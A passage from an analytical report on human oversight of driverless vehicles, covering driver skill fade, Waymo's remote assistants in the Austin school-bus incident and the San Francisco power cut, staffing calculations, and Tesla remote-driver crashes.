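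Racers who had used ordinary shared control improved their lap times about a fifth as much as those who had used the teaching software. Racers who practised alone improved most, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice as the group with the teaching software. When drivers parked from an unfamiliar angle, those who had used the teaching software improved more than seven times as much as those who had used ordinary shared control. Each group had only ten people and practised for two laps or four parking attempts. The researchers present the work as a way to prevent skills from fading, but they measured learning and did not test how long the skills last.

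There is even less evidence that experienced drivers lose skill. Merat and Louw list loss of skill among the effects of long automation use, but the only source they cite for it, "Hampton, 2016", appears to be the audit of airline pilots, which Matthew Hampton signed. An online study in *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) suggested that initial learning matters more than later loss. None of these studies tested drivers' manual skills before and after months or years of automated driving. The month-long trials described earlier recorded drivers' attention but not their skill.

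Drivers may keep their skills better than pilots because many still drive a lot by hand. Someone who drives 300 hours a year and uses automation for 95% of that time still drives manually for 15 hours. But those hours may include only parking and short trips on quiet streets. Automation takes away little practice at emergency swerves, which are rare in manual driving too, but far more practice at judging what other road users will do next. If drivers resemble pilots, they will keep the ability to steer but gradually get worse at anticipating hazards, a change that a short test of car control would not detect.

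An experiment could distinguish lost skill from temporary unreadiness by testing people before they start using automation and again a year later. The researchers would run the later test twice, immediately after automated driving and after 20 minutes of manual driving. A matched group that didn't use automation would show how much skills change anyway. Problems would point to unreadiness if they disappeared within the 20 minutes and to lost skill if they remained.

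### Why remote staff face the same problem

A remote driver who drives to work every day may still be out of practice at remote driving, which requires judging distance from cameras, allowing for latency and doing without the feel of the road. Remote assistants must interpret unfamiliar scenes, which is closer to the mental work that pilots found hardest. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes the same difficulty in the military, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

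Better driving software gives remote drivers less practice. If a fleet has 50 remote drivers and needs remote driving ten times a day, each drives once every five days on average. If the software improves and the fleet needs help only once a day, each drives once every 50 days. The company could restore the original frequency by giving all the work to five people, but they would still rarely face unusual situations, and the company would have fewer practiced drivers if many vehicles needed help at once.

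A company may also have a financial reason to let skills lapse. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their illustration, which uses invented figures, staff catch 75.0% of errors when a less informative checker first fails, but only 21.5% when the best one does, because the organisation with the best checker has stopped routine practice. The organisation expects this loss of skill and accepts it to save money, so the loss is not a result of complacency.

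Training that starts only after a problem appears may come too late. Suppose staff lose 10% of their ability each month and new training takes four months to help. To still meet the required standard in the last month before the training helps, after three monthly losses, they would have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 times that standard.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Regular manual driving has the most support as a way to keep skills from fading, though the evidence comes from pilots and is mostly correlational. What pilots practise matters as well as how often. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but only two also switched off the display that shows them how to move the controls. Following it gives little practice at reading the other instruments. By the same reasoning, a driver who steers while the car controls the speed gets little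 practice at judging when to brake.

Practice on real journeys also carries risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus crew who chose to fly an approach by hand in fairly good weather at East Midlands airport. The pilot could not keep the approach stable, and the tail struck the runway. Investigators named inadequate manual skill as a significant factor. If automation makes a trip safer, each trip a driver makes by hand for practice adds some risk, which has to be weighed against better performance in a later emergency. Practicing on quiet roads in daylight would limit that risk but leave out the hardest situations.

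Simulator refreshers avoid the danger and can include rare events. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain mental flying skills. But in their own study, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with odd instrument readings in airline training did no better in the fault test than the others. The researchers suggest this was because the training covered only a few familiar faults. Remote staff who rehearse the same few blocked-road scenarios could have the same problem.

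Simulator results may also overstate how well someone will cope in a real emergency. Ebbatson notes that people probably perform better in simulator tests, and that the study's simulator reproduced sideways motion poorly. A remote driving simulator would need realistic delays and camera faults to prepare drivers for them. A simulator might reproduce a remote driver's work better than a car owner's, because the remote driver already works from a screen.

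Planted failures can reveal whether skills have faded. In Casner's experiment, hidden faults exposed weaknesses that the pilots' own reports of their training would have missed. Gan and Gan propose regular tests in which staff must find known errors without automated help, but they have not tried this in a workplace. A company could mix recorded road scenes with known correct answers into a remote assistant's work, provided that the assistant's answers to them never reached a real vehicle. Testing drivers would require a simulator or a closed track. The earlier braking experiments suggest that encountering failures keeps drivers more alert, but they do not show that occasional tests preserve skill over months or years.

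## Waymo's remote assistants: a wrong answer and an overloaded queue

Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car cannot confidently interpret a scene, it sends a question to a remote assistant, whom Waymo calls an agent. Agents do not watch the cars between questions, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that test operators and owners find difficult. But they have only seconds to understand a street they have just started looking at, and agents can answer a question only when one of them is free. In January 2026, an agent gave a wrong answer, and a car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Three weeks earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had led to more questions than agents could answer promptly, and cars waited in the road.

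### From question to answer

Waymo described its remote assistance process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could continue without help. Software assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of task. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent replies, then waits for a request from another car. Waymo says the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds".

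The car keeps driving itself while it waits for a reply. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent replies. They can also reject a reply. In one of the company's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

A team of senior agents in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

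Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the letter, reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, though not all the vehicles are on the road at once. Around half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The fleet drives about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty, so the average mile can receive at most 11 seconds of an agent's attention. At 20 mph a mile takes three minutes, which means agents can watch the cars for at most about 6% of the time. This supports Waymo's claim that nobody is secretly driving the cars.

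The claim about the "vast majority" of requests is less informative because requests differ so much in importance. A car can keep driving while an agent checks the cabin, but it may have to wait until someone confirms that it can cross a junction. An average over all requests is little help in judging the ones that make a car wait.

### A school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

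Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

In the crashes described earlier, the driving system made an error and the supervisor failed to correct it. Here the car had stopped correctly, and the supervisor's answer set it moving. Koopman and Osyk's formula for harm, f × q, leaves this out because it counts only the system's own failures. An assistant's mistakes need a separate term:

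harm rate = f × q + r × e

Here r is the number of requests per mile in which safety depends on the answer, and e is the chance that the answer is dangerously wrong and the car accepts it. If cars sent one such request every 1,000 miles and accepted a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of them, Waymo's fleet would act on one dangerous answer per million miles, or about four a week.

### The wording of the question and the agent's view

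The NTSB has not yet established why the agent answered "No". The question may have contributed, because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" is correct if either condition is false. An agent who could see a bus but no lights might have answered "No" without being sure.

A wrong "No" could have led to a child's death, whereas the car was empty and would have lost only a minute or so if the agent had wrongly said "Yes". The question should therefore be worded so that an unsure agent gives the cautious answer. If it were "Are the bus's lights off and its stop arms folded?", an unsure agent would say no and the car would stay where it was. A "cannot tell" option would also help, if the agents do not already have one.

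The agent had to judge from what the car's cameras showed. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a very short look could miss them, though the stop arms would be harder to miss. Four cars had already driven past the bus, which could have suggested that its signals were off. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing cars had prompted the Waymo car's question. If so, other drivers' illegal passing led the car to reconsider a correct decision.

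Experience could also have misled the agent. If most of the buses in such questions are parked or have their lights off, "No" is usually the right answer, and people often miss hazards that rarely appear. Waymo told Markey that it measures agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining.

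*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, suggests two other explanations, but neither fits well. One is that the agent had no US driving licence, but Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The other is that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture, but the typical delay between a car and Waymo's US centres is 0.15 seconds each way, too little to matter when the bus stood there while four cars went by.

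### Why the car did not reject the answer

According to Markey's office, every company said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Waymo's letter describes how the car checks a suggested path against its sensor data and refuses or waits if something is in the way. But the lane past the bus may well have been clear, in which case this check would not have kept the car stopped. Driving on broke a traffic law, and the car had requested help to determine whether that law applied. This is the most likely explanation, though the NTSB has yet to confirm it.

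A car could still weigh an answer against its own evidence. Suppose that its software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active despite a "No" is

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16

That is about a one-in-six chance of driving past children as they board, so the car should stay where it is and ask another agent. A second "No" from an agent judging independently would cut the probability to about 0.4%. But two agents looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake, and second opinions take up time that other cars may need.

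### The other school bus incidents

Austin's school district has documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo attributed the problem to software that let cars drive on after stopping. It finished updating the cars in November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December.

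The January incident happened after that update, as did one on 25 March that the NTSB is also investigating, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterwards. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March, but schools were closed for part of that time.

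Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, argued that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, had hit nobody in these incidents and do better around buses than human drivers (TechCrunch's *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly calculated that they are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered. Human drivers also did badly on East Oltorf Street, where five of them passed the same bus.

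Koopman also criticises Waymo for rejecting the Austin district's request to keep its cars off the roads during school bus hours. Agreeing would have protected the children without depending on the software or an agent. One reader replied that a car that is much safer overall may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. But Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses for a few hours a day and still provided most of that benefit.

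Nobody outside Waymo and the investigations can tell how many of these incidents involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Markey asked Waymo to disclose every event in which remote assistance played a part, and the company treated that information as confidential.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) gave this timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services.

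| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are dark, and cars cross without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts sending cars back to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the parking and return of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

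Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the day, emphasised that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

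The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours. Waymo has not said how long they actually lasted.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move. City officials complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them, since the surge in requests had slowed its emergency hotline too.

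No car had to avoid an imminent collision while it waited for an agent, so seconds mattered less than on the Volvo test track. How long a car could acceptably wait depended on the needs of other people, such as the patient who needed the ambulance.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that waits in this way should count as high automation (Level 4). Smith argues that a car has not reached a proper minimal risk condition if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. If the car depends on an agent to get out of that position, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better classification. Smith has campaigned for four years to tighten SAE International's definition of the minimal risk condition.

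### How many vehicles one person can support

The number of agents a fleet keeps busy on average is

agents busy = vehicles × requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

The rates in this table are invented. The 800 cars in the power cut are close to the actual number.

| Situation | Vehicles on the road | Requests per vehicle per hour | Minutes per request | Agents busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
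| Normal day, all cities | 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Power cut, affected city | 800 | 12 | 1 | 160 |
| Power cut, all other cities | 1,200 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

On the normal day, 70 agents are more than enough, and each could support 120 cars if requests came back to back. In the power cut, the company needs 170 agents, and each can support only five cars in the affected city. No single ratio of cars to agents is therefore safe, because staffing that leaves most agents idle on an ordinary afternoon may be far too low if the power fails that evening.

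The formula assumes that cars keep sending requests at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new ones, so the queue eventually stops growing. Suppose each car in the dark area drives for five minutes between requests. With ten agents busy elsewhere, the other 60 can answer 60 requests a minute, so about 300 cars (60 × 5) are moving at any time. Agents are dealing with another 60, and the remaining 440 are waiting. Each waits about seven minutes (440 ÷ 60) at every dark junction where it needs confirmation.

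A better driving system could make this worse. Waymo told Markey that its cars send fewer requests per mile than they used to, and that it will adjust its staffing as the rate continues to fall. Suppose ordinary requests halve and the company halves its agents to 35, but dark junctions stay as difficult. On a normal day, the agents would be no busier than before. In a power cut, however, only 30 would be free for the affected city, and 620 of its 800 cars would be waiting for about 21 minutes each. Oversight would have become less reliable as the software improved, even if all the remaining agents were attentive and well trained.

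Growth has mixed effects. A larger company with the same ratio of agents to cars has more agents, and if trouble is confined to one city, those who usually serve other cities can help. But it will probably also have more cars in the city that loses power. Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, and the company reportedly planned to expand to 20,000.

### Requests that arrive together

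Even on a normal day, a company needs more agents than the average number busy, because requests sometimes bunch up by chance. If cars send requests independently, the standard deviation of the number of busy agents is the square root of the average, or about 4 for an average of 17. A company with 30 agents would then have all of them busy only about 0.2% of the time.

That calculation fails when requests have a common cause. Suppose that the average is still 17, but requests arrive in groups of 20, for instance because a closed road holds up 20 cars at once. If the time per request follows an exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing theory, then for groups of b requests

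variance = average × (b + 1) ÷ 2

The standard deviation rises from 4 to about 13. To cover three standard deviations above the average, the company would need about 56 agents instead of 29 for the same amount of work.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied this problem mathematically for a remote support centre. In their main scenario, the group of requests comes from a single vehicle. As the vehicle approaches a confusing scene, a computer simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends each to a different person, so that an answer is ready whichever one happens. A company can also send the same scene to several people, because their combined answer tends to be more accurate. Both practices make the system safer but increase the support centre's workload.

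Daw and colleagues recommend choosing the number of staff so that the chance of exceeding their capacity stays below a target, such as 1%. In their looser version, the company limits the chance that everyone is busy when a group of requests arrives, so at least part of the group usually gets help immediately. Their stricter version limits the chance that too few staff are free for the whole group. The two versions are the same if requests arrive one at a time, but the stricter one can require many more staff when groups are large.

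Using data on vehicles from 2018, Daw and colleagues found that staffing a support centre takes far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. Waymo's figures of 70 agents and 3,000 cars agree with this. But the power cut kept generating requests for hours, so a centre with enough spare staff for short bursts could still have fallen behind.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith has seen companies with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would. Pictures from San Francisco showed Waymo cars blocking one another. If five cars are in a line and an agent answers the one at the back first, that car still cannot move, and the junction may have changed by the time it can. Answering the front car first could free all five.

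### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since created an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so managers can act sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which tells the cars to expect dead lights and reduces requests.

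Reducing requests has the larger effect. If each car in the earlier example sent three requests an hour instead of 12, the affected city would need 40 agents instead of 160, and the existing 70 would be enough. However, cars would cross more dark junctions without an agent checking their decisions. Waymo says its cars recognise dead lights confidently in most contexts. The 7,000 crossings partly support this, though agents had approved an unknown share of them.

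Koopman told Fortune that the stalled cars were an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. By Waymo's timeline, it did so 55 minutes after the surge in requests. An earlier suspension would have prevented new passenger trips, but the cars would still have had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space.

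It is harder to judge what would happen in an earthquake. A map of the blackout would not help cars interpret rubble or damaged roads, and mobile networks might also fail. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact, but in San Francisco many stood at junctions while the connection still worked. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

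Other companies describe more direct protection against an overloaded queue. Zoox, which also runs driverless taxis, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if necessary. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither has published how its system performs when many vehicles need help at once.

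At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said that it now ranks problems by priority and gives its hotline staff more training. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that Waymo told the commission in May about its procedures for major disruptions, and that the commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trams and buses, citing the power cut. The commission's staff rejected the objection because road safety is the responsibility of the Department of Motor Vehicles, a separate agency.

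### What the companies have not disclosed

The staffing formula requires the rate of requests and the time each takes, and neither number is public. Senator Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff help, and all seven refused to say. Its report concluded that the companies are hiding how far their vehicles depend on people. The report comes from one senator's office rather than a committee, but the companies' published replies support the finding.

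Waymo called its request rates trade secrets and added that little could be learned from the number, because cars often send requests they turn out not to need. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that companies count differently and that figures go out of date quickly. These are fair objections to ranking companies by a single number, but they do not apply to figures that measure the oversight itself, such as how often a car has to wait for a reply, how long replies take in the busiest hour of the year, and what share of answers are wrong.

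The secrecy is also inconsistent. Waymo treated the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential in the same letter that gave both numbers. Two weeks later it declined to give the ratio to San Francisco's supervisors. In early January it had refused to tell the state regulator how many cars stalled in the power cut, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks after that refusal, it disclosed the number of stops but reserved the right to keep such data secret in future.

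In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and confirmed that the company's policies and practices followed an industry guide. The audit is evidence of orderly training and procedures, but it took place before the power cut, and following the guide did not prevent the overload.

### Closed motorway lanes and police signals

In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls that covered its entire fleet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Police had to do this at some San Francisco junctions during the power cut. In the next one, a car that no longer asks an agent before crossing a dark junction will have to recognise an officer's signals by itself.

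The other recall followed 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which cars entered closed motorway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes three cars that drove into roadworks and another that briefly used the hard shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways, and Waymo then withdrew from motorways nationwide.

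Rivers also cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A car may be very good at avoiding collisions and still misread a row of cones. Remote assistance offers little protection against that kind of error, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request help. Keeping the cars off motorways does protect road workers, but only until Waymo decides that the software is ready for them again.

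## Remote drivers: three Tesla robotaxi crashes and the Cruise crash of 2023

Waymo's agents advise a car that drives itself, while Tesla's remote staff can also take control of the company's robotaxis and drive them from an office. In three crashes between July 2025 and May 2026, a remote driver took over a stopped Tesla robotaxi to help and drove it into a fixed object. None of the cars was travelling faster than 9 mph, and the only reported injury was minor.

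### Monitors in the car and drivers in an office

Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitor was an employee who could call remote staff for help. Tesla began taking monitors out of the cars on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a blog post critical of the company.

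The change took months. As late as August, Bonk (2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*. Tesla told California's regulator that its ride service there used partial automation (Level 2) with a driver in the seat.

On 3 September Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Anyone with a licence can climb into a stuck Model Y and drive it away, but nobody can do that with a Cybercab. Tesla therefore needs remote driving more as it replaces Model Ys with Cybercabs.

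Tesla's letter to Senator Markey of 26 March 2026 sets out the rules for remote staff, who work in Austin and Palo Alto. They watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. They can advise the car, change its route, restart its systems or nudge it a short way forward or back. If all of that fails, they may drive it. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Before accepting commands, the car checks the quality of the connection and the health of its own systems. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that a car in a bad position can move without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

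### A fence, a barricade and a tree stump

Tesla kept its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential until May 2026, when it released all 17 it had filed by then. Two of those crashes involved a remote driver, and the third, in Houston, happened that same month. The table relies on Tesla's own accounts, taken from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* for the first crash, NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) for the January crash, and NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) for the Houston crash.

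| | Austin, July 2025 | Austin, January 2026 | Houston, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for help | The safety monitor | The safety monitor | Not stated |
| Why | The car would not move forward | Help with navigation | The car had stopped on a dead-end road |
| What the remote driver did | Sped up, turned left and mounted the kerb | Drove straight ahead | Drove onto a grassy slope and kept going |
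| What the car hit | Metal fence | Temporary barricade at a building site | Hidden tree stump |
| Speed | 8 mph | 9 mph | 2 mph |
| Harm | Minor injuries to the monitor | Scraped wing and tyre | Property damage |

Tesla did not describe what any of the three remote drivers could see or explain why they failed to stop, but the accounts rule out some explanations. The weather was clear in the January and Houston crashes. All three drivers kept within the 10 mph limit. None of them had to react to something suddenly moving into the car's path, because the fence, barricade and stump were stationary.

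*Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) reports that in the July crash, the remote driver "gradually increased vehicle speed" while turning toward the left side of the street. That suggests a misjudged turn more than a lapse in attention. The driver may not have known how far the wheels had turned or how close the kerb was. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports that the monitor was hurt but did not go to hospital.

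The January crash happened at 3:44 a.m., and a barricade without lights can be hard to see on video in the dark. The damage was to the car's front left corner, so the driver may instead have seen the barricade and thought there was room to pass. It is difficult to judge a gap to within a few inches when the view comes from a camera and not from the driver's own position.

In Houston the obstacle was hidden, and a driver in the car might have hit it too. But that driver would have felt the car leave the road and tilt, and could have got out to look at the grass. The crash happened at 2:26 in the afternoon, so darkness was not a factor.

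A monitor was present for the first two crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that this person was behind the wheel, although Tesla recorded no driver for the car in January. If Engadget is right, someone with a brake pedal and a full view of the street let a colleague in an office drive the car into a barricade. Even a monitor in the passenger seat could have moved to the driver's seat while the car was stopped. The monitor had asked for help and may have assumed that the remote driver could see the danger, much as the Volvo drivers assumed that the car would brake.

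### What distance takes away

A driver in a car can turn their head, lean forward to see past a pillar and judge distance with two eyes. A remote driver sees only what the cameras cover, on a flat screen. Dirt or glare on a lens affects both the software and the remote driver, who may be called in because the images are poor and then have to rely on those same images.

The remote driver also loses the feel of the car. When a wheel touches a kerb, a driver in the car feels a jolt through the seat, and most people lift off the accelerator by reflex. A remote driver sees only a slight shake of the picture, and sees it late. Sound may be missing too, though Zoox, whose remote staff may advise the car but not drive it, told Markey that they can hear the car's surroundings as well as see them.

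The third thing a remote driver lacks is knowledge of the preceding minute. Someone riding in the car would know, for example, that it had passed a building site or had already tried twice to turn round. Tesla's operators join when software assigns them, so they start with a stationary car on a street they have never seen.

This last problem should be the easiest to fix, because the car is standing still. A 30-second recording played at triple speed would take ten seconds to show how the car got into trouble. Waymo already uses recordings of real events to train its agents. The software could also require the operator to look at every camera view before the car accepts a steering command.

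In a February 2026 filing to Californian regulators, Tesla (2026) wrote that operators based in the United States have better situational awareness, know local driving customs and get a better connection. By then, two of its US operators had crashed cars in Austin. Knowing local customs does not help an operator judge the distance to a fence. The filing also called the operators' work "safety- and sometimes time-sensitive", but a month later Tesla told Markey that its cars can drive safely without remote help. Both statements can be true if a car stops safely but in an awkward place.

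### Delay, in milliseconds and metres

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how long data takes to travel between their vehicles and remote staff. The table converts each one-way delay into the distance a car covers in that time.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance at 8 mph (metres) | Distance at 40 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100 to 140 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
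| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Nuro | 200 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Motional, car to person | 300 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Motional, person to car | 80 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | | |

The five companies that gave figures all say that their staff do not drive the cars. Tesla, whose staff do, gave none.

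A remote driver would face a delay in both directions, as video travels to the driver and commands travel back to the car. Over Motional's connection, the two delays add up to 380 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels 6.8 metres. The delay also makes steering harder, because a driver who turns the wheel and sees no effect tends to turn it further, and then has to correct once the video shows the car's response.

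Markey's office cites a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If the 300 milliseconds covers the whole loop from camera to wheel, Waymo's US connection would reach it, because its 150-millisecond delay would count twice, once in each direction. Neither Markey's office nor the companies could cite a comparable threshold for remote advice.

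But delay probably does not explain Tesla's crashes. Suppose the January driver had Waymo's 300 milliseconds of total delay and was otherwise as quick as the alert supervisor in the earlier truck example. At 9 mph, the car would have needed about 9.2 metres to stop, 1.2 metres more than with a driver in the seat. Anyone who recognised the barricade from three car lengths away could have stopped in time, so the remote driver more likely failed to see it or misjudged where the car would go.

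The location of remote staff affects delay less than Markey's office suggests, at least within one country. Light takes about 8 milliseconds to travel 1,000 miles through glass fibre, and Waymo's centres in Arizona and Michigan have equal delays. Distance matters more across the Pacific, where a 12,000-kilometre cable adds about 60 milliseconds each way, more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds that Waymo reports for the Philippines.

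### How often remote driving ends in a crash

Companies file crash reports only after a crash, so every remote intervention that appears in one ended in a collision, as Electrek observes. Judging the remote drivers would also require the number of times they took over without a crash, which Tesla has not released.

Motorhead has since found five crashes with a remote driver among the 43 that Tesla had reported for its robotaxis since July 2025. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the remote driver took control. Three have happened since Tesla started removing monitors. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) also gives a total of over 40 incidents.

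Motorhead puts the distance driven without monitors at nearly two million miles by the end of September. If all three of the later crashes happened on those miles, the risk depends on a rate that can only be guessed:

| Miles between remote takeovers (invented) | Takeovers in two million miles | Takeovers that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 667 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 67 |
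| 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 7 |

The fleet moves down this table if a better driving system needs rescuing less often but the crashes do not decrease in proportion. The crashes might decrease more slowly because the remaining rescues would be the difficult ones and the remote drivers would have had less practice.

Remote drivers caused about 12% of the reported crashes but can have driven only a tiny fraction of the miles, so their crash rate per mile must be far higher than the software's. That comparison is harsh on them because they drive only where the software cannot continue, and their crashes have been at low speed. Motorhead also contrasts Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, which have filed 2,700 or more crash reports since 2021, none involving a remote driver. But those companies do not let remote staff drive, so the absence of such crashes shows that they follow their policy and is little evidence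 of how risky remote driving is.

The way Tesla coded the reports makes the pattern easy to miss. According to Motorhead, Tesla listed the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, and in two of them it did not list a remote operator in the report's driver field. Someone counting crashes from those fields would blame the software for a person's mistake. The Houston crash was the first that Tesla coded as remote operation.

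### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A driverless car can do serious harm at the speeds Tesla allows its remote drivers. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do. It drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman trapped underneath, reaching roughly 7 mph.

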